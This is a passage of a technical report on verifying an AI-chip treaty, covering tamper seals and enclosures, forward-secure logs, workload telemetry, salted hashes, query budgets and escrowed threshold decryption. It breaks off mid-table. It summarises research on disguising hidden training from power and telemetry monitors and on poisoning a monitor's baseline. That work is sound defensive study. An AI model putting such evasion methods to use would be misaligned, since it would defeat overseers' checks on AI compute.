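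Electronic seals also record when they are opened. The IAEA's Electronic Optical Sealing System sends a pulse of light through a loop of optical fibre about every 125 milliseconds. If someone opens the loop, the seal records the date, time and duration of the opening. A foil of fine wires lines the seal's housing to detect drilling, and the seal deletes its keys if anyone opens the housing. An emergency battery that lasts about ten years always holds enough power to delete the keys.

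Seals that record events are probably the closest existing devices to a tamper log for AI chips. Sandia National Laboratories reports that in 1998 the IAEA wanted such seals to store 1,000 events, each with a time and a unique serial number. The events had to include tampering with the wire or case, the seal's condition, and anything an inspector did to the seal. An older model could store only ten events from its fibre loop.

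By mid-2025 a newer electronic seal was in use at eight facilities in four states. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) puts the reliability of the agency's field systems, including electronic seals, above 99.9%, or fewer than one failure per thousand uses. A treaty on AI chips would need many more seals. At this rate, a data centre with 10,000 sealed accelerators could have up to ten failures each time inspectors read all the seals.

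A seal is useless if someone can open the container without disturbing the seal. IAEA inspectors therefore check the seal's wire and the container as well as the seal itself, but Sandia National Laboratories warned in 2013 that containers still received too little attention. An accelerator's enclosure may be harder to check than a steel cask, because it needs openings for power, data and cooling.

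### Enclosures that detect a break-in

FIPS 140-3, an American standard for devices that hold cryptographic keys, has four levels of physical protection. Level 1 requires none, and level 2 requires seals or coatings that show tampering, according to SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained*. At level 3, each seal needs its own number, and the device should erase its unprotected secrets as soon as it detects tampering. Level 4 extends detection to the entire enclosure and adds protection against deliberately induced faults, according to AMD's *Physical Security*.

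*Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) gives examples of the top two levels. Amazon's key-management device, at level 3, has a hard metal case with a removable cover and a tamper switch inside. IBM's 4767 processor, at level 4, has a security mesh around it as well as voltage and temperature sensors. In April 2025 only four products on sale had reached level 4, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*.

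The mesh is a dense pattern of fine conductors in the enclosure wall. Electronics measure its resistance or capacitance continuously, and a drill that breaks a conductor changes the reading. The measurements have to continue when the chip is off, so the device needs a battery.

Enclosures with a physically unclonable function need no battery, because the device derives its key from capacitance measurements that change when someone pierces the wall. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) notes that the owner can switch such a device off completely. But deriving the key may take seconds, and some attacks are faster, so designers add quicker sensors that work while the device is running.

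Heat and other environmental changes also alter the measurements, so the device has to correct some errors before it computes the key. Suppose it takes 1,000 readings and can correct 50 wrong ones. The key survives if a hot day alters 30 of them, but it also survives if an attacker alters 30 on a cool day. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes this as a dilemma between sensitivity to attacks and tolerance of the environment.

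The designers of the FlexHEG enclosure for accelerators have considered all these techniques. They think an enclosure that shows tampering would be enough for checking past behaviour, but that promises about future use would need one that also disables the chip. They would add sensors for radiation, lasers, voltage and temperature, and let each one trigger the response independently, so that an attacker could not succeed by defeating a single part. This also increases false alarms. If each enclosure had ten sensors and each sensor gave one false alarm in a hundred years, a data centre with 10,000 enclosures would have about three false alarms a day.

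The position of the enclosure wall determines whether a technician can repair a leaking cooling part without breaking in. If the wall runs between the chip and its cooling plate, a technician can replace the plate without opening the enclosure, but the wall has to be very thin and conduct heat well. Alternatively, the coolant can circulate in a closed loop inside the wall and pass its heat to a second loop at the boundary. A technician would then have to break in to repair a leak, so an honest repair would look like an attack. Designers have to choose between these layouts years in advance. Spare accelerators inside the enclosure would also help, because nobody would need to open it after the first few failures.

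### A ten-day test with needles

A large enclosure is hard to wrap in a mesh, so Staat and colleagues tried radio waves. Antennas inside a metal case measure how the waves travel between them, and any new object changes the pattern. A technician can open the case, close it and record a new reference pattern, which is impossible with a mesh. For treaty use, an inspector would have to watch the technician do this, because the new pattern would include anything the technician had hidden inside.

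Under ideal conditions, in an empty metal box, the system could detect a needle 0.1 mm thick at a depth of 16 mm. A harder test used a working server with fans. The researchers drilled holes in its lid, and for ten days a robot repeatedly pushed a metal needle 1 mm thick through them to a depth of 40 mm. Meanwhile, the server alternated between idle and full load about every three hours, and its processors warmed and cooled by more than 20 °C.

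Before the test, the researchers recorded 300 readings under random loads and discarded the 30% of radio frequencies that fluctuated most. They set the alarm threshold so that no reading from the untouched server exceeded it. A laboratory instrument detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 holes, while radio chips that cost less than $5 detected it at 90 to 108.

These are good results, but the researchers got zero false alarms by choosing a threshold that fit the readings they had. Readings from a new server or a hotter week could still exceed it. All 117 holes were in the part of the server that the antennas covered well. The needle could also enter about 50 holes outside that part, and the underside of the main circuit board was probably exposed too.

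The researchers did not test ageing, humidity, vibration or transport shocks, any of which might change the radio pattern without any tampering. They also did not try plastic probes, which radio waves might pass through. Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, still count noise and signal manipulation among the method's main problems. They report better sensitivity and robustness after adding a surface that can change how the waves reflect inside the case.

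### How often attackers win

There are few public figures on failed seals and enclosures because manufacturers tend to keep their designs and the known attacks secret. Some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated. Someone broke an older IBM security processor, but nobody has publicly broken the current ones. Staat and colleagues cite successful attacks on payment terminals and on the tamper sensors of individual chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concludes that states can probably defeat the best available enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate.

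Imperfect seals can still deter large-scale tampering. Suppose an attacker has a 95% chance of opening a seal without leaving a visible trace, and inspectors later check every seal. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who opens 100 seals has only a 0.6% chance of leaving no visible trace on any of them. But an attacker who needs only one chip, to copy a single model or key, still has a 95% chance of avoiding detection.

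### A log that an intruder cannot rewrite

An intruder who gets past the enclosure may also be able to reach the log. If the log is an ordinary file, the intruder can delete the line that records the opening.

A message authentication code, or MAC, is a short tag that a device computes from a message and a secret key. Nobody can compute the right tag without the key. If the device used the same key for every entry, an intruder who found it could rewrite the whole log. Bellare and Yee's solution, called forward security, is for the device to keep replacing its key and destroying the old one. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that takes little computation to protect a log on a machine that an attacker may later capture.

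In a simple version, the device works as follows:

1. Inspectors install a random secret key, k(1), before the owner receives the chip, and keep a copy.
2. When event *i* happens, the device writes an entry m(i) and computes the tag t(i) = MAC(k(i), m(i), t(i−1)). The tag therefore depends on the new entry and on the previous tag. The first entry uses an agreed starting value in place of a previous tag.
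3. The device computes the next key, k(i+1) = H(k(i)), where H is a hash function.
4. It erases k(i).

Suppose an intruder breaks in just after entry 100. The device now holds k(101), so the intruder can forge entry 101 and everything after it. To change entry 100, they would need k(100), which the device has erased, and nobody can run the hash backwards to recover it. The inspectors still have k(1), so they can compute all the later keys, check each tag in turn and find the first altered entry. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the intruder cannot read the earlier entries either.

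Erased keys must be unrecoverable. Flash can retain deleted data, so the keys belong in memory that loses its contents quickly without power and has its own small battery. This version also gives the inspectors too much power. Anyone with k(1) can forge the entire log, so a hostile inspector could log a false opening and blame the owner. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter (2012), in *BAF and FI-BAF*, propose logs with signatures that anyone can verify, which would let the inspectors check the entries without being able to write them.

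### Deleted endings and heartbeats

The chain of tags does not by itself reveal that someone has cut off the end of the log. Suppose entries 98 to 100 record the break-in, and the intruder deletes them and hands over the first 97. Every remaining tag is still correct, because each depends only on what came before it. The inspectors see a valid log that stops early, and the owner can claim that the logging device broke down.

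The intruder cannot continue the log from entry 98, because that requires k(98). If the device continues with k(101), the missing numbers reveal the deletion. The deletion therefore goes unnoticed only if the log appears to have ended for good, which is a good reason to treat a dead logging device as a possible attack. Yavuz and colleagues want logs to prevent selective deletion as well as forgery.

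Regular heartbeats solve most of this problem. The device writes an "all OK" entry every five minutes, say, even if nothing has happened, and sends a hash of the log so far to the inspectors' server. An intruder can then hide only what happened since the last hash arrived. If each hash is 32 bytes long, 10,000 chips would send about 92 megabytes a day, which is very little for a data centre. The IAEA's remote equipment sends similar data about its condition every night, but a nightly report would let an intruder hide up to a day of events.

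The server can also answer each heartbeat with a fresh random number, which the device includes in its next entry. The device must have written that entry after it received the number and before the server received the new hash. Inspectors therefore know when the entry was written to within a few minutes, even if the owner has changed the chip's clock.

Network failures will produce many gaps. The device can keep writing heartbeats during a failure and send them when the connection returns, which will usually account for the gap. But if someone opened the enclosure during the failure and copied the current key, they could have forged the remaining heartbeats. Entries from a period without contact are therefore good evidence only if other evidence shows the enclosure stayed closed.

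### Proving one entry without showing the others

An owner may want to show investigators a single log entry, such as a fall in coolant pressure just before the opening. Investigators would normally need the whole log, including years of restarts and repairs, to check that entry against the hash on the server. A Merkle tree, which arranges hashes in layers, lets them check it without seeing the other entries.

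A log of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries holds about ten years of heartbeats if the device records one every five minutes. The device hashes every entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 524,288 hashes. After 20 rounds of pairing, one hash remains, called the root, and the device sends it to the server.

To prove that the pressure entry is in the log, the owner discloses the entry and 20 hashes, one from each round. The first is the hash of the neighbouring entry. The investigators hash the pressure entry, join the result to the neighbour's hash, hash the pair, join that result to the second hash, and so on. If they get the root on the server after 20 rounds, the entry was in the log when the device sent the root. The proof takes 20 × 32 = 640 bytes.

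The other 1,048,575 entries stay hidden if the device mixes a different secret random number into each one before hashing it. Without these numbers, most entries would be easy to guess because they contain only "all OK" and a time.

A Merkle proof cannot show that an entry is absent from the log. The owner can prove that the log records a fall in pressure, but not that it records no second opening. A simple remedy is to include running totals in every heartbeat, such as the number of openings and restarts so far. The owner can then disclose one heartbeat from before the repair and one from after it. If the total number of openings rose from zero to one, the device recorded exactly one opening between them. The two proofs together take 1,280 bytes.

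### What the log gives away

A tamper log records when someone opened the enclosure, when the chip restarted, which firmware versions it ran and when technicians worked on it. The log contains no weights, training data or users' questions, and it does not show what the chip computed. An examiner may be able to guess from restart times when a training run began or crashed, but could learn much more from records of the workload.

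Some owners will still object. A foreign intelligence service could use firmware versions to identify chips with known security holes. Repair times show how often the hardware fails, which the chip maker might prefer to keep private, and in a military data centre they might show when staff were busy. The IAEA generally does not pass detailed information from its equipment to individual states. A similar rule for tamper logs would hardly hinder the investigation. The operator would have to consent to disclosure, but the developer and the users have little reason to refuse.

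### The log of the leaking cooling part

Suppose the log of the accelerator with the broken seal contains these entries. The times are invented.

| Time | Entry | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 01:58 | Coolant pressure falls | Supports the owner, though someone could have caused the leak |
| 02:04 | Chip powers off | Fits both a repair and an attack |
| 02:09 | Enclosure opens | Confirms the opening and fixes its time |
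| 02:09 to 08:09 | None | Undecided |
| 08:09 | Chip starts with approved firmware | Very weak support for the owner |

The pressure entry is the owner's best evidence, provided its hash reached the inspectors' server before 02:09, because nobody could then have added the entry later to support the story. It would be stronger if the pressure sensor were inside the enclosure, where the technician could not interfere with it before the opening. The last entry is much weaker because the technician had spent six hours with the open device by 08:09, and anyone who had copied the current key could have written it.

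At one heartbeat every five minutes, the log is missing about 72 entries. If the logging device had its own battery, it should have kept writing while the accelerator was off, so investigators would want to know why it stopped. Perhaps the technician disconnected the battery for safety. If the entry numbers skip ahead by about 72 at 08:09, the device wrote the missing entries and someone removed them. If the numbers continue without a break, the device was probably off. But an intruder with the current key could produce the same numbering, so an unbroken sequence does not clear the owner.

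A FlexHEG device that had wiped its keys at 02:09 could not have signed the reports that resumed at 08:09. If the new entries carry valid tags, the keys survived the opening, so either this enclosure only records tampering or its wipe failed. In both cases, the technician may have had a chance to copy the keys. I would replace them before trusting any further report from this chip, whatever the investigation finds.

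The log cannot show what the technician did inside. For important nuclear material that is hard to reach, the IAEA covers the likely theft routes with two devices that do not share a weakness, such as a seal and a camera. A camera facing the rack would help here, and data centres usually have cameras already. Advance notice would help with planned repairs. The IAEA lets facility staff attach IAEA electronic optical seals, as long as inspectors check the seals before anyone removes them. Under a similar rule, a technician could reseal the accelerator at 08:09 without waiting for an inspector.

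### Logs signed by a suspect chip

Researchers published physical attacks in 2025 that undermined attestation on commercial confidential-computing hardware. A valid signature still shows that someone used the right key, but that may have been an owner with physical access to the hardware. Investigators should therefore treat a log signed by the suspect chip itself as one the owner could have written.

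Forward security protects log entries written before a key is stolen, but this helps less under a treaty, where the suspected thief is often the owner, who has had the chip since delivery. An owner who extracts the first key, k(1), on the first day can compute every later key and forge any log, including its heartbeats. The log is therefore useful only if the inspectors install k(1) and close the enclosure before delivery, and if the enclosure then keeps the owner out or shows that they got in.

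If the owner breaks the chip's protection in March, the hashes that the inspectors' server received in February are still useful as evidence. But the chip cannot show when the break happened, so investigators would have to rely on the last physical inspection that found the enclosure intact. If inspections are yearly, one successful attack could cast doubt on up to a year of entries.

The simplest improvement is to move the log from the accelerator to a separate device with its own key, preferably from another manufacturer, so that one published attack does not defeat both. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* mentions a possible location for such a device, a management module that plugs into the server. Operators can replace this module without replacing the main board, and it already has access to readings such as power use. The module is not on the main data path,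 so an attacker could more easily feed it false information about a workload. That matters less for a tamper log, which mostly needs data on power, temperature and the state of the seal. The module would need its own sealed enclosure, and its wires to the sensors would also need protection.

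## What workload records reveal about a model

An audit record covers what a chip computed, while a tamper log covers what people did to it. An audit record could hold anything from a count of working hours to a copy of the model. Encryption can keep it from outsiders, but whoever decrypts it sees every field, so the treaty parties have to choose the fields carefully. They also have to choose early, because a field added later will be missing from all earlier records.

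The table lists possible fields, roughly from least to most revealing. The rival could be a competing company or a foreign intelligence service that has obtained the record.

| Field | What an investigator learns | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of use | Whether the chip ran when its owner says it was idle | How busy the owner's chips are |
| Total operations | Whether a training run could have passed a treaty limit | The rough size of the model |
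| Power draw | Whether the chip was idle, training or answering users | The same, and the rhythm of the training |
| Memory use | Whether the declared model would fit | An upper limit on the chip's share of the model |
| Traffic between chips | Which chips worked together | The model's size and how the developer splits it up |
| Hashes of code | Whether the chip ran an approved program | Which public software the owner uses |
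| Hashes of weight snapshots | Whether weights that the owner produces later are the ones the chip held | Which public model the chip ran, if the hash is a plain one |
| Weight snapshots | The weights themselves | Part or all of the model |

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) says one advantage of limits on computation is that outsiders can check them without seeing proprietary details. It is referring to cloud companies, which already know how much computation their customers use. Disclosing only the total amount of computation keeps the weights and data private, but a rival can still infer a good deal from it.

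### From operations to parameters

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter (weight) for each token (a word or part of a word). This gives the usual approximation C = 6ND, where C is the total number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

Suppose a leaked record shows that 1,000 chips trained one model for 30 days, each averaging 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Thirty days are 2,592,000 seconds, so

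C = 1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁴.

The rival now has one equation with two unknowns, so it must guess the ratio of tokens to parameters. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that about 20 tokens per parameter give the best model for a fixed amount of computation, as the blog post *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* (2026) explains. If D = 20N, then C = 120N² and N = √(C/120), or about 93 billion parameters. If the rival instead assumes 200 tokens per parameter, then C = 1,200N² and N is about 29 billion.

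Real ratios vary at least this much. Epoch AI's *Training tokens per parameter* lists about 26 for Nemotron-4 340B and 96 for Qwen2-72B, both from 2024. A rival who knew that Qwen2-72B took 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations and assumed 20 tokens per parameter would infer 158 billion parameters, more than twice the true number. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put recent models at 20 times the Chinchilla ratio, or about 400 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the model in the example would have only 21 billion parameters. However, a rival who has studied the developer's earlier models might guess the ratio quite well.

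The estimate is less reliable for sparse models, which contain many groups of parameters, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. C therefore depends on the number of active parameters. DBRX has 132 billion parameters, of which 36 billion are active, according to the *Synthetic pretraining tracker*. Even with exact values of C and D, the formula would give 36 billion instead of the total.

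The formula 6ND does not describe reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts at a task and learns from their scores. Generating a token takes only about two operations per parameter, and the developer may discard many of the attempts. If half of the 1.04 × 10²⁴ operations went to reinforcement learning, then at 20 tokens per parameter the other half would imply 66 billion parameters instead of 93 billion. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* expected reinforcement learning to soon take up most of the computation for leading models, and warned that a single total can understate what a model can do. Investigators might therefore want separate totals for each stage of training, but these would also improve a rival's estimate.

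Traffic records remove much of the uncertainty. In data-parallel training, several copies of a model process different data and combine their updates after every step. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the traffic per step as N × b × 2(d − 1)/d, where b is the number of bytes per value and d is the number of copies. If each copy in the example occupies eight chips, there are 125 copies. With two bytes per value, each copy sends about 370 GB per step if the model has 93 billion parameters, and about 117 GB if it has 29 billion. A rival could easily tell these apart, then calculate the number of training tokens from C.

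This traffic is also easy to find outside the machines. *MonkeyTree* (2026) found that, in two training jobs on 128 GPUs, it was 7.5 times as large as the traffic between successive layers for Llama3-70B and 29.4 times as large for GPT3-175B. Traffic from sparse models is again harder to interpret, because the data determine which experts exchange messages. Li and colleagues found it only partly predictable.

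### What experiments have recovered

Basic readings can show whether a chip is training a model. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine readings a second from NVIDIA GPUs, including power, temperature and memory use. Over 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. They then used 20 families of methods to disguise training, and tested each family on a classifier that had not been trained on it. Accuracy fell to 43% on the hardest family.

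The owner's software reports these readings, so the owner could forge them. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped a current probe around the power cables of an H200. From five-second recordings, they separated training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on models the classifier was not trained on. Three of four methods of disguising training failed at least 99% of the time. The fourth, which mixes small weight updates with inference, evaded the classifier in 12% to 52% of recordings, depending on the model. Adding a rule that detects the brief dip in power during an update cut this to 2% or less. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. All these results come from a single chip and models with 4 to 21 billion parameters.

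Power draw is a less reliable measure of how much a chip computed. *FLOP around and find out* estimated total operations from the power draw of two older V100 GPUs, with a median error of 12.9%. A small neural network that also used memory and traffic readings reduced this to 10.4%. Because the estimated number of parameters, N, depends on the square root of total operations, C, a 10% error in C changes N by only about 5%, much less than a wrong guess about the token ratio would. But disguising the workloads raised the median error to about 25%, and the worst estimate was 41% too low.

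An owner determined to cheat could hide even more work, because the energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the values and the chip's voltage, all of which the owner controls. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements on A100 GPUs to calculate how much hidden work a power record could fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times the most work the machine could do in the declared format, which is possible because hidden work may use a faster format. A schedule designed to match the expected energy hid at least 0.41 times that maximum. If the verifier can also rerun the declared work at known chip settings, among other restrictions, the worst-case bound falls to 0.059.

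Honest owners have more to lose from these records than cheats do. An honest developer does not disguise its training, so a rival who gets its power records can expect accuracy near the top of these ranges, but an inspector has to plan for accuracy near the bottom because a cheat may disguise its training.

Radio emissions can reveal a model's design. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded emissions from five consumer GPUs running models, and identified the number and types of layers with 97.6% accuracy and each layer's settings with 94.0%. The method worked up to 6 metres away and through walls, but it did not recover the weights. Separating the emissions of thousands of accelerators running side by side would probably be much harder. Still, raw recordings from a fast sensor may contain more information than intended, so it would be safer to store the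 classifier's result and delete the recording.

Network records are also informative without message contents. In *LLMPrism*, Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025) used the times, addresses and sizes of data flows on a production cloud platform. They also needed the platform's map of which GPUs sit in which machine, because the network switches do not carry traffic inside a machine. With this map and one minute of records, they identified 19 training jobs among 2,880 GPUs. In five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, they correctly identified whether each communicating pair of chips was combining updates or passing data between layers. In another job of the same size, they reconstructed the timing of the training to within 0.3%. This would give an investigator a good check on a declared workload, but it would also show a rival how the developer organises its training, which is valuable engineering knowledge.

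Users can lose privacy too. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes work by McDonald and Bar Or, who inferred the topics of users' questions from the size and timing of encrypted messages. Gargiulo and Kulp cite researchers who reconstructed users' text from a sparse model's choice of experts. A detailed traffic log from a chip that answers users might therefore be more sensitive than one from a chip that trains a model.

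### Salted hashes

Hashing protects secret weights, but it can reveal which public model a flagged chip was running, because anyone can download a public model's weights and hash them. Suppose a rival downloads 100 popular models, splits each into eight shards in 20 plausible ways, and hashes every shard. If every model is as large as the 70-billion-parameter one described earlier, that makes 16,000 hashes of 17.5 GB each. A computer that hashes 1 GB per second would finish in about three days. If one result matches the chip's record, the rival knows the model and which part of it the chip held.

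Shavit's formula, h = H(*w*), would allow this search because it uses a publicly agreed hash function and nothing secret except the weights. A model is safe from the search while its weights are secret, but if its developer publishes them two years later, anyone with the old hashes can find out when and where it ran.

The remedy, as with short log entries, is to mix in a secret random number, called a salt, before hashing. The formula becomes h = H(*r*, *w*). The chip gives the salt *r* to the owner and only *h* to the inspectors. A rival who guesses the weights correctly cannot confirm the guess without the salt. In a dispute, the owner reveals *r* and *w* to whoever performs the check. The salt needs to be about 32 bytes long. A 20-bit salt would have only about a million possible values, and a rival could try them all.

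Each snapshot needs a new salt, because a reused one would give identical hashes whenever two chips held the same weights. But new salts also prevent investigators from comparing hashes to see whether a chip's weights changed between snapshots, as they could with plain hashes. Weights that stay the same for a month suggest inference, while weights that change between snapshots suggest training. The firmware could compare the snapshots itself and record only whether the weights had changed.

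Other hashes need salts too. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips attach a "receipt" to each intermediate result, and this receipt could include hashes of the training data. An unsalted hash of a well-known book would reveal that the developer had trained on it. Hashes of code pose the same problem, since much of the software that runs AI models is public. To compare a code hash with a list of approved programs, investigators would need to get the salt from the owner.

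### Ways to disclose less

Workload records could give coarse ranges instead of exact values. If a record shows only that a run took between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations, a rival who assumes 20 tokens per parameter would estimate that the model has between 91 and 289 billion parameters. But investigators could not use this range to check a limit of 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the range boundaries should include the treaty's limits.

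Coarser power readings may do little to protect a model's secrets, and readings that are too coarse may ruin the evidence. Gargiulo and Kulp reduced their sampling rate 256-fold, to about 39,000 readings a second, with little loss of accuracy. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a test for a whole data centre that looks for the regular rise and fall in power at each training step, roughly once a second. The test detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, but the meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Hourly averages would hide this pattern from both rivals and investigators.

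Delaying access to workload records protects commercial plans, because a model's size is much less valuable to a rival six months after release than during training. However, a prohibited 30-day run would have ended long before anyone saw the record, and its owner could have copied the model elsewhere by then. Shavit's sampling plan, by contrast, is designed to catch a run within 30 days of its end. Delay also does little to protect users, whose medical questions are still sensitive after six months.

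With a threshold, investigators learn only whether a total is above or below a limit. This hides the exact size of the model, but it also hides whether the total was just under the limit, and an owner might split training into stages that each stay below it. If the limit is 10²⁵ operations, two stages of 6 × 10²⁴ each pass, although the finished model took 1.2 × 10²⁵. The receipts that Petrie and colleagues propose would address splitting by tracing the operations behind a set of weights back to the random numbers that training started from. The device would add up the operations from every stage before comparing the total with the limit.

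Investigators could also get a yes-or-no answer about whether the chip's activity matched its declaration. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests recording a chip's power draw during approved work and later checking that the draw stays close to this baseline. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built such a monitor for one H200 running a small model, using only data from idle time and inference. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 accelerators would have about 1,100 false alarms an hour, so the monitor would need a stricter rule or a second check.

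With only the bare answer, investigators would also have little chance of noticing a faulty test. Kimpson used 340 five-second windows of declared work to set the alarm threshold. Adding 18 windows of training to that set stopped the monitor from detecting one form of hidden training, and the monitor did not raise more alarms on honest work. A trial with undisguised training would not have exposed the fault either, because the monitor still flagged more than 99% of it. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the baseline recording closely, so they would see more of the owner's work at the start in order to see less of it later.

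A person or program still has to compute each answer from the full record. Baker and colleagues point to Confidential Computing and to zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. Neither can prevent investigators from learning too much if they can ask unlimited questions.

### Why questions need a budget

Suppose a model has 93 billion parameters, and investigators know only that the number is a whole number of billions from 1 to 1,024. They may choose any value and ask whether the number is above it. They ask about 512, 256 and 128 billion, and each answer is no. The answer for 64 billion is yes, so the model has between 65 and 128 billion parameters. Six more questions, about 96, 80, 88, 92, 94 and 93 billion, leave 93 billion as the only possibility.

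Each answer halves the range, so after *k* questions a range of size R has shrunk to R/2ᵏ. Ten questions reduce 1,024 possibilities to one, and another ten would give the parameter count to within about a million. Each question looks harmless on its own, and most could pass for a check against some limit.

A budget caps the number of answers about each secret. Three yes-or-no answers can narrow the range to an eighth at best. The budget has to cover everyone who might share answers, or ten treaty parties could ask one question each and combine the results. It also has to cover related fields, since questions about total operations, memory and traffic can all help determine the size of the same model. Refusals should count as well, because if an owner refuses only when the answer would be embarrassing, the refusal effectively reveals the answer.

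Fixing the questions in advance helps even more. Ten thresholds chosen beforehand divide the range into only 11 parts, whereas ten questions that each depend on the previous answer can divide it into 1,024. However, investigators then cannot follow up on a surprise without negotiating a new question. A treaty might reserve a few questions for this purpose and require both sides to agree on each one.

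Budgets mainly protect small secrets, such as the size of a model or the length of a training run. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model at two bytes each contain 1.12 trillion bits, and a yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, so nobody could copy the model by asking such questions. In the case of the leaking cooling part, investigators might first ask whether the rack's independent meter showed the accelerator drawing power between 02:09 and 08:09. A yes would contradict the owner's claim that nothing ran, and neither answer would help a rival estimate the model's size.

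## Escrowed audit records and joint decryption

Investigators can find out what a chip did during a disputed hour only if a record of it survives and someone can read it. An owner who keeps the only copy could lose it, but giving inspectors a readable copy would show them everything in it long before any dispute. Escrow can avoid both problems. The chip encrypts its audit records, and archives outside the owner's control keep copies. A panel of key holders, drawn from the treaty parties and neutral bodies, can jointly decrypt a record when agreed conditions are met.

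*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes that chips keep activity logs, which inspectors would analyse to check that the chips ran only licensed code and stayed within their declared purposes. Nobody appears to have built an escrow for such logs. The techniques for building one come from computer security and proposals for nuclear arms control, and are untried on AI chips.

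### From the chip to the archive

Suppose each accelerator writes one audit record an hour. The record could then pass through these steps:

1. The firmware collects the agreed fields, such as the number of operations and the salted hashes of the weights.
2. At the end of the hour, the chip picks a new random key, *K*, and encrypts the record with it.
3. The chip encrypts *K* with the panel's public key. Anyone can encrypt with this key, but decryption takes the panel. The result is a wrapped key.
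4. The chip signs a hash of the encrypted record and the wrapped key, sends the hash to the inspectors' server, and erases *K*.
5. The owner stores the encrypted record and the wrapped key together, and at least one outside archive keeps a copy of both.

Wrapping a key in this way is an old idea. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015) describe it in *Keys under doormats* as a common suggestion for giving police access to encrypted data, which they oppose. The chip can also wrap *K* for the owner, who may want to read the record.

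Ten thousand accelerators produce 240,000 records a day. If each record takes 10 kilobytes, they total 2.4 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. Keeping copies outside the owner's control prevents the owner from destroying evidence, but spies could also steal the copies now and decrypt them later if they ever get the means.

### One key for each chip and hour

With a new key each hour, the panel can unwrap the key for one chip and one hour, which opens no other record. If a chip used the same key all year, opening one hour for investigators would give them access to all 8,760. Shorter windows would be more precise, but one-minute windows would require 14.4 million wrapped keys a day instead of 240,000.

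In the case of the leaking cooling part, the accelerator's own records would help very little, because it was off from 02:04 to 08:09 and could record only a few minutes before the repair and the time after it. The neighbouring accelerators' records are more useful, as long as their own enclosures stayed closed. If one of them recorded traffic at 04:00 with the chip that was supposedly off, the owner's account is false. To check all seven neighbours for the five full hours of the shutdown, the panel would need to unwrap 35 keys. The neighbours' work during every other hour would stay secret.

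### Splitting the panel's key

Whoever holds the panel's secret key can open every record, so no single person or government should have it. Shamir's secret sharing can split the key into shares so that a set number of them can recover it and any smaller number reveals nothing about it.

The simplest case uses a straight line. The secret is the line's height at zero, and each holder gets the line's height at a different nonzero point. Two points determine the line, and therefore the secret. For every possible secret, there is a line through any one holder's point, so one holder alone learns nothing about the secret.

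For a threshold of *t* holders, the line becomes a polynomial, f(z) = s + a(1)z + … + a(t−1)zᵗ⁻¹, where *s* is the secret and the other coefficients are random. Holder *i* receives f(i). Any *t* holders can recover *s* by multiplying each share by its Lagrange weight and adding the results. *Secure Computation of the kth-Ranked Element in a Star Network* (2019) gives holder *i*'s weight as the product of j/(j − i) over the other holders *j* who take part.

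On its own, this method has two weaknesses. The dealer who chooses the key and hands out the shares knows the whole key. The holders also have to assemble the key to use it, and whoever assembles it can then decrypt everything encrypted with it.

Distributed key generation needs no dealer. Each holder picks a random polynomial, sends every other holder one value of it, and adds up the values received. The sums are shares of a combined polynomial that nobody has seen. *ETHTID* (2021), a scheme in which a council discloses information on the Ethereum blockchain, generates its key this way and includes a procedure for settling disputes between members. A council member can later submit the assembled master key for checking. Assembling the key may suit a secret due for publication, but for an AI panel it would expose every record encrypted to that key.

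Threshold decryption avoids this because each holder applies its share to the one wrapped key in dispute and returns only the result. According to the survey *Computing Blindfolded on Data Homomorphically Encrypted under Multiple Keys* (2020), Desmedt and Frankel designed such a method for ElGamal encryption, a public-key system. Their version needed a trusted dealer, but distributed key generation can now replace the dealer.

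### A worked example with three holders

Suppose any two of three holders can decrypt. The arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 23. All parties know the base number g = 4. Powers of 4 repeat every 11 steps because 4¹¹ leaves a remainder of 1, so the holders calculate exponents and shares modulo 11.

Each holder picks a secret line, sends each of the others its value at their number, and publishes 4 raised to the line's constant term:

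| | Secret line | Value for holder 1 | Value for holder 2 | Value for holder 3 | Published number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder 1 | 2 + 4z | 6 | 10 | 3 | 4² = 16 |
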